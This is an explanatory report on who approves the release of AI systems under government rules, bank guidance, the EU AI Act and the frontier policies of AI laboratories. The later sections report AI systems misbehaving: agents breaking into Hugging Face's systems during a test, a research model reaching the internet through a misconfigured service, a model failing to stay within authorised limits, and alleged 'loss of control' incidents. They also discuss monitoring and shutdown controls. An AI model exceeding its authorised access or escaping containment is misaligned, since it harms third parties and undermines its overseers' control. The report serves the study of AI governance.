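A single approver for every system would be too senior for most of them or too junior for a few. Canada's federal government avoids this through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people and businesses, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. An assessment places each system at one of four levels. Systems whose likely effects are more serious and lasting are placed at a higher level and need a more senior approver.

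The 2023 version of the directive required no approval for systems at the two lower levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed requiring approval at those levels too.

| Level | Likely effects of the decision | Approver in the 2023 text | Approver in the 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or no impact; reversible and brief | None | Assistant deputy minister responsible for the program |
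| II | Moderate impact; likely reversible and short-term | None | Assistant deputy minister responsible for the program |
| III | High impact; can be difficult to reverse | Deputy head | Deputy head |
| IV | Very high impact; irreversible | Treasury Board | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the most senior official in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers. Under the 2023 text, an assistant deputy minister was responsible for testing and monitoring a level II system, but nobody had to approve it for production. The draft would require that approval.

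The Government of Canada amended the directive on June 24, 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger senior-level accountability among the improvements. That is consistent with the draft's change at levels I and II but doesn't confirm that the final text kept it. The final text differs from the draft elsewhere, since the current assessment tool cites different clause numbers for some of the same duties. A department should therefore use Appendix C of the amended directive to identify its approver, not the table above or an old copy of the directive.

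The grading deserves as much scrutiny as the table because it determines who decides. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a team answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. The level depends on the risk score as a percentage of the maximum. Level II runs from 26% to 50% and level III from 51% to 75%. If the team earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the tool takes 15% off the risk score.

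A system with 95 risk points (56%) is at level III, so the decision belongs to the deputy head. If the team also earns 60 points for safeguards, the risk score falls to about 81 (48%) and the system drops to level II. Under the draft, an assistant deputy minister would then decide, whereas the 2023 text required no one to approve the system. Some deduction is reasonable because good safeguards reduce risk, but it means that a few answers about safeguards can remove the most senior person from the decision.

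Under the instructions, teams should also select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, but for questions about risk it means that a team that hasn't investigated its system's effects could get a lower level than a team that has.

Canada has some protection against an inaccurate score. The team must complete the assessment when design begins and again before production, and publish the final version. Under the draft, outside experts would review the assessment as well as the system at level II and above. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* also recommended that the responsible assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming compliance and that the department submit it before production. A company that copies the four levels should copy these checks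 too, or at least let someone outside the project change the score.

At levels III and IV, a person must also make the final decision in each case. This safeguard is separate from approval, because an officer who rejects a bad recommendation protects one applicant but doesn't decide whether the department should use the system.

### Exceptions in US agencies and accountability in UK banks

In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, OMB sets additional rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. The assessment must include an acceptance of the risk and a review by someone in the agency who wasn't involved in developing the system.

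The memorandum lets the agency's chief AI officer waive a required practice for a particular use. The officer must first determine in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.

Waiving a requirement is not the same as accepting the risk it was meant to reduce. If the retailer had a similar rule, its compliance officer could waive the test on 2,000 past conversations, but the head of customer operations would still have to decide whether to release an untested agent. It is better for different people to hold these powers, because an approver who can also waive tests may be tempted to do so when bad results seem likely.

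UK banking guidance assigns responsibility for model risk overall rather than for individual systems. *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23), published in 2023 by the banks' supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for managing model risk, and the board to approve the framework and set how much of that risk the bank will accept. The manager's role needs the regulators' approval, and the regulators can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

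This senior manager is accountable for how the bank approves its models but doesn't have to sign for each one. A large bank may have thousands of models, too many for one senior manager to sign for individually, as a rule like the one at CMS would require. The drawback is that the manager may never have heard of the model that fails. They can still fairly be held accountable for whether the bank had a list of its models, had independent people validate the important ones, and gave the approvers clear limits. A retailer with one refund agent should use NIST's arrangement, but if it had 300 agents it would also need the PRA's, with one executive accountable for the approvers.

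### What outside bodies contribute under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places different duties on the provider, the company that supplies a high-risk system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For example, the retailer would be the deployer if it bought and used a tool that ranks job applicants, a use the Act generally treats as high-risk.

Before selling the tool, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment. For hiring tools and most other high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does this without an outside body. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the system and gives the signer's name and function. By drawing up the declaration, the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance, and it must keep the document for ten years.

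Some systems need a conformity assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. The provider of a biometric system, such as one that recognises faces, can assess the system itself only if it has fully applied the relevant European standards or specifications. If it hasn't, or if none exist, a notified body must do the assessment. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, those laws determine whether an outside body is needed.

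A notified body can keep a system off the market by refusing a certificate, but it never takes over the provider's responsibility. The provider still signs the declaration, and each customer still has to decide whether to use the system. The retailer's hiring tool won't have had even this check. The retailer should treat the supplier's declaration as a signed promise from a company with something to sell, useful mainly because the supplier can be penalised if it is false.

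As a deployer, the retailer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the tool works, and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain systems. None of these duties specifies who at the retailer may approve the tool, so the retailer has to settle that through its own delegations of authority. If the retailer builds a hiring tool for its own use, it becomes the provider as well and has to assess and sign for its own system.

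These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a buyer who wants a signed declaration has to ask for it in the contract.

### One approver or a committee

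Most of these arrangements leave the decision to one accountable person, but Canada sends its most serious systems to a committee of ministers. Companies often use committees too. A committee can combine expertise in fraud, privacy, employment law and language models, which no one person has, and five people are harder to pressure or mislead than one.

A committee also has more chances to notice a problem, but this advantage depends heavily on its members reading as carefully as if they were alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five members has a 30% chance of spotting a flaw in the test report, independently of the others. The chance that at least one spots it is then 83%. If each member skims the report because the others have it too, and the individual chance falls to 10%, the committee's chance drops to 41%. A single approver who reads carefully enough to catch half of all flaws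 would do better.

The bigger weakness of a committee is that, after something goes wrong, it may be impossible to find anyone who judged the risk as a whole. Each member can truthfully say that they relied on the lawyer about the law and on the engineer about the tests, and that they would have voted differently if someone had objected. A committee can also accept a risk that no member would have accepted alone, since each carries only a fifth of the blame.

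A committee is useful mostly for its advice, and an organisation can get that advice without giving the committee a vote. NIST allows a group or an office to act as assessor, but describes the authorizing official as an individual. At CMS, the chief information officer consults the heads of security and privacy before deciding. The retailer could do the same by asking its specialists for written opinions on the refund agent and letting the head of customer operations decide. If the approver goes against one of those opinions, they should write down why. It may also make sense to let a specialist block a release on a narrow ground, such as a breach of privacy law, because the approver isn't entitled to accept that risk.

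More than one approver is necessary when no single person has authority over everything at stake. If the refund agent also served a partner company's customers, the retailer's head of customer operations couldn't accept risks on the partner's behalf. NIST's control catalogue, as CSF Tools reproduces it, provides for joint authorization by several officials, who may come from different organisations. The officials record their agreement in the system's security and privacy plans. For the refund agent, the agreement should state which losses each approver accepts and who can stop the agent. It should also require both signatures before the agent goes live, so that neither company can impose the agent on the other's customers.

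## Who decides on releases at the AI laboratories

When an AI laboratory releases a model, it accepts risks that fall largely on other people. The retailer's head of customer operations accepts up to $10,000 a day in mistaken refunds, which the retailer itself pays. But if a laboratory releases a model that helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients, who had no say in the release, bear most of the loss.

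The laboratories still largely write their own rules on who may approve a release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy for severe risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An ordinary product failure can fall outside these policies, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 did when it made ChatGPT flatter its users.

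### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership, which decides on releases, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model that reaches the framework's "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

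The advisory group consists of leaders from several parts of OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then assesses the residual risk and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Leadership can reject the advice. Appendix B of the framework defines leadership as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, and gives that person the power to accept the residual risk. Sam Altman, the chief executive, can therefore delegate the acceptance of risk, which a US authorizing official can't do.

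OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision. In September 2024, its Safety and Security Committee gained the authority to delay launches over safety concerns (Peters, *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*). The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a delay, but he wouldn't say whether it ever had.

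The company can release a model unless the committee acts, which is a weaker check than requiring the committee to approve each release. The committee also learns about major releases from briefings by the company's leaders, whom it oversees, so it could miss a problem that they missed or played down.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. This record would contain two parts of a complete approval, the residual risk and the review triggers. But the framework assigns legal compliance to OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in the EU, and refers readers to Appendix B for the details of who decides.

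In August 2026, OpenAI also said that it was preparing a new version of its April 2025 framework, and it paused its largest planned training run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). During an internal test the previous month, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The added monitoring requires about 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

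There is also a dispute over who does the assessing at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The answer affects how reliable the advisory group's advice is, because that advice can only be as good as the reports the group receives.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, is the most recent account of the process. A model now needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before public release. This is an improvement on treating internal use as part of development. The post is less definite about who conducts the reviews. It says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's committee, but it doesn't specify which decisions either group sees.

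### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to agree on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether any deployment that depends on it may go ahead. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, carries out the policy and also approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models.

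The process begins with a Risk Report, in which Anthropic's experts describe the dangers of its models, the safeguards, and why they believe the benefits justify the remaining risk. Other employees criticise the draft, and outside experts usually do too. The chief executive and the officer then receive the report with those criticisms attached, but can set them aside when they decide. Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

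A second approver is most useful when they can safely refuse. The policy doesn't specify who appoints the Responsible Scaling Officer, who can remove them, or what happens if they disagree with the chief executive. If the chief executive can replace an officer who keeps refusing, the arrangement is closer to one approver with a senior adviser. The rules on complaints provide some protection, since staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and complaints about the officer also go to a board member.

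The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report when a major part of the decision to proceed is "marginal risk", the argument that a dangerous model adds little danger because competitors offer similar ones. Requiring more approvers for this argument is sensible because commercial pressure makes it attractive to a company. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major part. The chief executive and the officer have the final say over the report before it reaches the board, so they could avoid a vote by giving the argument less prominence.

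In other cases, the board has to use its ordinary power over the company's executives. The Trust's influence is less direct, because it elects and removes a majority of the directors but can't dismiss the chief executive itself, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the company's filing for a stock market listing. The Trust also advises leadership on major decisions, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Its power over the board could change the company's direction over months, but is poorly suited to stopping a release that is only days away.

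Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each release, so the approval its policy specifies most carefully is of a report covering several models. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. If it releases an internal model to staff between reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Anthropic can learn from this review, but staff may have been using the model for months by then.

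Earlier versions of the policy were stricter on paper. They committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. For example, Anthropic will delay if it has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

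Anthropic argues that a pause by one company could let the least careful developers set the pace. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. These points are fair, but the company's freedom to revise or drop its commitments is a reason to give any such policy limited weight. The board approves changes after consulting the Trust, and it approved five versions between February and July 2026.

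### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires committee approval before the general release of a model that reaches a capability level that could enable severe harm. Staff prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low, and the "appropriate corporate governance body" must find it adequate. The February 2025 version gave Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of such bodies. Google revised the framework in September 2025, so these names may be out of date. The revision also extended reviews to some large internal deployments.

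The requirement is stronger than OpenAI's in one respect, because a release can't proceed until a body has accepted the safety case. But an outsider can't tell from the policy which council will decide, who sits on it, or who answers for the decision.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares or advises | Safety Advisory Group, using staff reports | Internal experts, with comments from other staff and usually outsiders | Staff who write the safety case |
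| Who decides | Chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate" governance body |
| Who can overrule | The board | The board, through its ordinary powers; board and Trust must approve if marginal risk is a major argument | Not specified |
| Person or body | One office | Two offices | Bodies only |
| Can the decider set aside advice? | Yes | Yes | Yes, since the body judges the safety case itself |

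None of the three policies identifies an approver by name. This is normal, since people change jobs, but it means the name has to appear in the record of each release, and the laboratories don't publish those records.

### The disputes over the Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI to review important releases before they went out. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, OpenAI's directors met in the winter of 2022 to discuss three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, and Altman told them that the joint board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

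Around the same time, the directors heard about a second problem. Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the joint board's approval. Nobody had officially told the directors, and one of them learned of it from an OpenAI employee in a hallway after a long meeting.

Microsoft changed its account of the India test. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported a similar claim from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said colleagues had told him about the test. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed that its Bing search engine had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand.

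Hagey also describes a 2023 dispute about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version. In messages to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, Altman wrote that the legal department had said the model didn't need the joint board's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he hadn't told Altman that. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, included screenshots of the exchange in material he gave the directors before they dismissed Altman in November 2023.

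Sutskever gave sworn testimony in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. He said that most of his screenshots had come from Murati and that he hadn't checked some of his other claims with the people involved. Several accounts of Altman's conduct may therefore go back to one source, though this doesn't make the messages false.

OpenAI gave a more general public answer in March 2024, when it reported that a law firm had reviewed Altman's dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. That is compatible with Hagey's account, because a director can lose trust in a chief executive over a false statement about approvals even if the products are safe. The law firm's finding doesn't settle whether Altman knew that two of the additions lacked approval. He may have misunderstood what the joint board had agreed to,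 or treated an informal discussion as a decision.

A written record with just one line for each of the three additions to GPT-4, giving the decision, the date and the approver, would have settled most of the factual questions. Toner's request for proof seems to have worked for this reason. If Altman had brought such a record to the meeting, the directors wouldn't have had to depend on his memory or on one colleague's persistence.

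The record for the India test should have identified the model, the country and the number of users, and stated whether the joint board had to approve small experiments. The test was production because it reached real users, though Microsoft may have thought it too small to count as a release. If the record had included the model's identifier, Microsoft's spokesman could also have learned which model the test had used before he issued his denial. For GPT-4 Turbo, the lawyer could have written two sentences stating whether the model needed a review and why.

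All this would have let the directors correct a mistaken claim about an approval within minutes, without first deciding whether Altman was honest. It would not have proved what he believed or whether he meant to mislead anyone.

### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI's two most important release decisions of 2026 both concerned models called Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

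OpenAI released it anyway in a restricted form, beginning two days later. The version for general use refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. This amounts to two approvals with different scopes, much as Anthropic sells one set of weights as both Fable and Mythos. On November 5, OpenAI also introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which the company's news page, OpenAI's *Safety*, lists as a cybersecurity product. A cybersecurity product needs its own approval because its users will ask for what the general version refuses.

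Under the Preparedness Framework, the final decision on Astra belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. OpenAI announced it as the company's decision. The public knows the conditions of the release fairly well, but OpenAI has published no signed approval showing whether Altman or a designee accepted the risk, so the public does not know who would be accountable for the release. The minutes of the board's committee and any disagreement within the advisory group would normally stay inside the company.

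The second decision was a refusal. On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI confirmed in a post on November 18 that it is holding the model back, and said it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The refusal may therefore be temporary, but OpenAI hasn't said what result would allow the release.

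Outsiders don't know whether the testers, the advisory group, Altman or the board's committee stopped the release, so they can't tell how much confidence the decision should give them. If Altman held the model back on the testers' advice, OpenAI's leadership was willing to give up revenue for safety at least once. If he wanted to proceed and the committee refused, the board's oversight works, but leadership's judgement looks worse.

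OpenAI had also stopped work for safety reasons a week before that report. On September 20, a research model in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on a Chinese technology site. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

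On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. The company treats full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal it has not yet reached. If OpenAI does this, there will at least be a written argument for each run that someone accepted or rejected.

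### What outside checks add

Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor appointed under it could embarrass a company but couldn't prevent a release.

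State audit laws have more force but give auditors a similar role. Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits of large AI developers. California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would make AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct, which helps customers judge the auditor more than the model. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would instead let private bodies designated by the state certify a model, and its developer could use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. A developer could still release the model without the certificate.

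Audits mostly check whether a company followed its procedures. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, limited to compliance with the main procedural commitments. A similar audit of OpenAI in 2023 would probably have caught the missing approvals from the Deployment Safety Board, but it wouldn't have shown whether the additions to GPT-4 were safe.

Embedded evaluators work inside the laboratory, which brings them closer to the release decision. In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Altman promised OpenAI would match it. Later that month, OpenAI said outsiders would examine its safety cases, safeguards, model capabilities and serious incidents, as Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reported. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations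 for the first phase.

The four groups have different jobs under the agreements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR, which measures what AI systems can do by themselves, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

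Apollo's terms are the most fully described. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. These are decent terms for publishing findings, but they leave the release decision with OpenAI.

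Critics argue that the access falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to staff. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' repost of the NPR report, includes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. That is reasonable for a pilot, but an employee with doubts about a release would probably hesitate to ask the company's permission to discuss them.

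At Anthropic, the outside review of a Risk Report can arrive after the decision it concerns. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within another 30 days. The comments could therefore come more than five weeks after the chief executive and the officer approve the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at the report, and may later require this.

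The policy requires such a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model that could automate AI research and leaves out information that an outsider would need to judge the risk. The Trust gained the power to ask for a review, and to approve the choice of reviewers, in April, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). One review has already told readers more than a simple endorsement would have. METR agreed that the risk was low but questioned the methods in Anthropic's report, as thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

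Governments can intervene more forcefully, but mostly after a release. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's liability is for a court to decide. The strongest standing power is probably in Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply, but developers don't need its permission to launch a model.

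### Should the decision stay with the company?

The best argument for leaving the decision with the laboratory is that it knows the most about the model. Its staff can inspect the training data, rerun a test overnight and ask the engineer who built a safeguard how it fails. An outside body would depend on much the same evidence and take longer to understand it. Anthropic points out that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing its Risk Reports. A new government approval body would have to hire from a small pool of experts, many of whom work for the companies it would regulate.

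Delay can also do harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI can, for a brief period, give defenders an advantage by letting them find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. A slow approver might keep a useful tool from hospitals while criminals waited for a less careful developer to release one. This argument supports quick access for defenders much more than it supports general release, and OpenAI's restrictions on Astra show that a company can provide the first without the second.

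A laboratory's chief executive, like a US authorizing official, can pay for safeguards. The first objection to letting the chief executive approve releases is that the company earns the benefits while strangers may suffer much of the damage. Shareholders and staff can also press for an earlier launch. Anthropic has tried to reduce this conflict through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and warns investors that its public mission could lead it to delay or give up profitable opportunities. But the people who would be harmed have no vote on whether it does so.

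A company can also change the rules that bind it. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause, arguing that restraint by one developer doesn't help much if the others continue. If that is right, the remedy is a rule for all developers, which no laboratory's chief executive can make. Anthropic writes that third parties should ultimately determine whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI more modestly proposes that stronger public institutions run evaluations before deployment.

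Even people who want regulation still disagree about how much power outsiders should have. A draft federal bill from Anthropic leaked in October. According to a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which thezvi discusses, the bill would override much of state law and set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a model. Calvin's worry is serious, because a power that officials can almost never use would do little to change a laboratory's behaviour. If the bar is too low, though, a government could delay a model for political reasons while claiming to act on safety grounds.

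On balance, the laboratory should continue to make release decisions, but a public body should be able to delay the release of the few models that could cause a catastrophe. This power would resemble the narrow block that a privacy lawyer might hold over the refund agent. The public body would decide whether the developer had made an adequate case on a stated danger, such as large-scale hacking. It would have to meet a deadline and give written reasons, and it wouldn't choose the launch date or judge the product's quality. GPT-6 Astra would have been a natural first case, since OpenAI itself had placed it at the Critical level. A regulator would have needed to examine only the cyber safeguards and the rules for admitting testers, and it would not have reviewed most other releases at all.

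## From evidence to a recorded decision

An approver with undisputed authority can still decide badly, for example if the test report arrives after the company has announced a launch date. Doing the work in a fixed order helps. The approver first settles what the system must achieve. Testers then gather the evidence, and other people challenge it. The approver assesses the remaining risk only after that challenge, then decides and signs a record of the decision.

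### Criteria before tests

Under NIST's framework, the assessors write a plan with the objectives of the assessment and a procedure for testing each safeguard, and the authorizing official or a designated representative approves the plan. For the refund agent, it might contain four requirements (the details are again invented):

> 1. The agent handles at least 98% of 2,000 past conversations correctly.
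> 2. It makes no serious error in 1,000 other conversations, which staff pick at random and the builders have never seen.
> 3. The payment system rejects all of 200 attempts to exceed its limits.
> 4. The graders also mark how human staff handled the same 1,000 conversations.

The plan has to define a serious error. The retailer's estimate of $10,000 a day leaves out customers who don't get a refund they are owed, so the retailer defines a serious error as a wrongful refusal. In a wrongful refusal, the agent tells a customer who is owed a refund that none is due, and closes the case. The customer bears the loss and may never learn of the mistake.

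The approver should set the pass marks, because each one implies a view of how much risk is acceptable. The testers decide how to measure the system against them. The approver should set the marks before seeing any test results, because people who have already seen a failure can usually find a reason to call it minor.

Repeated attempts are a less obvious problem. Suppose a version of the agent wrongly refuses one customer in 1,000. It would have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 test conversations without a wrongful refusal. If the team tried three versions with that same error rate, each on its own sample, there would be a 75% chance that at least one passed. The plan should therefore require the testers to report every attempt. It should also require fresh conversations after each repair, because an agent that engineers have adjusted to fit the old ones will do well on them.

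### Assembling the file

NIST calls the approver's file an authorization package. It has four parts, which the retailer could adapt like this:

| Part of the package | Contents for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | One page on the main risks and the open questions |
| Security and privacy plans | The scope statement, each safeguard and who maintains it, and the plans for monitoring the agent and shutting it down |
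| Assessment reports | The results of every test, including failed attempts, and the testers' recommendations |
| Plan of action and milestones | Each fault that someone still has to repair, with the work, the resources and the dates |

The official can ask for more, such as a contingency plan. NIST wrote the package for security and privacy, so the retailer has to add evidence on how the agent treats customers.

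The system's owner assembles the package but can't change the assessors' findings. An owner who disagrees with a finding can attach a rebuttal. When engineers repair a fault, the assessors test the repair and record the new result alongside the original. The approver can then see, for example, that an agent failed in September and passed in October, and can ask what changed.

Each entry in the list of unresolved faults includes a recommendation on whether to finish the repair before or after authorization. For the refund agent, a fault that lets customers claim twice on one order has to be repaired before authorization. Trouble reading handwritten receipts could be repaired afterward, if a person handles those receipts in the meantime. NIST doesn't require an entry for a fault that the official accepts. The retailer would do better to list accepted faults too, because otherwise a later reader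 has to search the assessment reports to find out which faults the official knowingly accepted.

Some of the evidence will come from other organisations. Under NIST's framework, an official who relies on another organisation's package considers how old the results are and whether the system will run in a different environment. The monitoring plan also belongs in the file before launch, because monitoring is difficult if nobody has decided what to measure. According to ML Strategies (2025), the White House's rules for high-impact AI require agencies to keep monitoring for poor performance and harmful effects.

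### Having someone challenge it

Before the approver relies on the file, people who did not help build the agent should try to find fault with it. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), three US bank regulators call this "effective challenge". The guidance appeared on April 17, 2026 and replaced SR 11-7, from 2011, so a bank policy that still cites SR 11-7 is out of date.

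Effective challenge requires reviewers with enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. At the retailer, the engineer at the next desk has the expertise but probably not the independence. An accountant from internal audit may be independent but unable to tell whether the test conversations were too easy. Organisations most easily overlook standing. A junior analyst may understand the agent, be independent of its builders and write an excellent memo, but still lack the standing to require a response.

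The regulators add that a review's quality depends on its rigour rather than on the reviewers' place in the organisation. For the refund agent, a rigorous reviewer might regrade 200 of the conversations without seeing the first grades, and ask why the whole sample came from September. They might also ask whether a simpler agent that drafts refunds for a person to send would do nearly as well.

Validation, the regulators' term for checking whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie, generally comes before first use. An urgent business need may justify using the model before validation is complete. In that case, SR 26-2 advises the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. For example, if half of the retailer's call centre staff resigned in November, the approver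 could let the agent answer questions about deliveries while the testers finished their work on refunds.

SR 26-2 isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. It therefore wouldn't cover the refund agent if a bank ran it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, repeats the exclusion in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) and announces a forthcoming request for information about banks' use of such AI.

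The three qualities of a good reviewer still apply when the system is the refund agent, since none of them depends on how the model works. The guidance also asks reviewers to examine a credit model's assumptions and the theory behind it, which regulators call its conceptual soundness. Nobody can yet do this for a language model with similar confidence, and the supplier may also withhold its data and methods. Reviewers therefore have to rely more on tests of what the agent does.

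Bank examiners have been asking about these systems despite the exclusion. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, from unnamed sources, that regulators were using existing frameworks, including model risk management, to assess banks' AI. By October, regulators wanted to know how banks limit, monitor and approve AI agents' actions and how they would shut the agents down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

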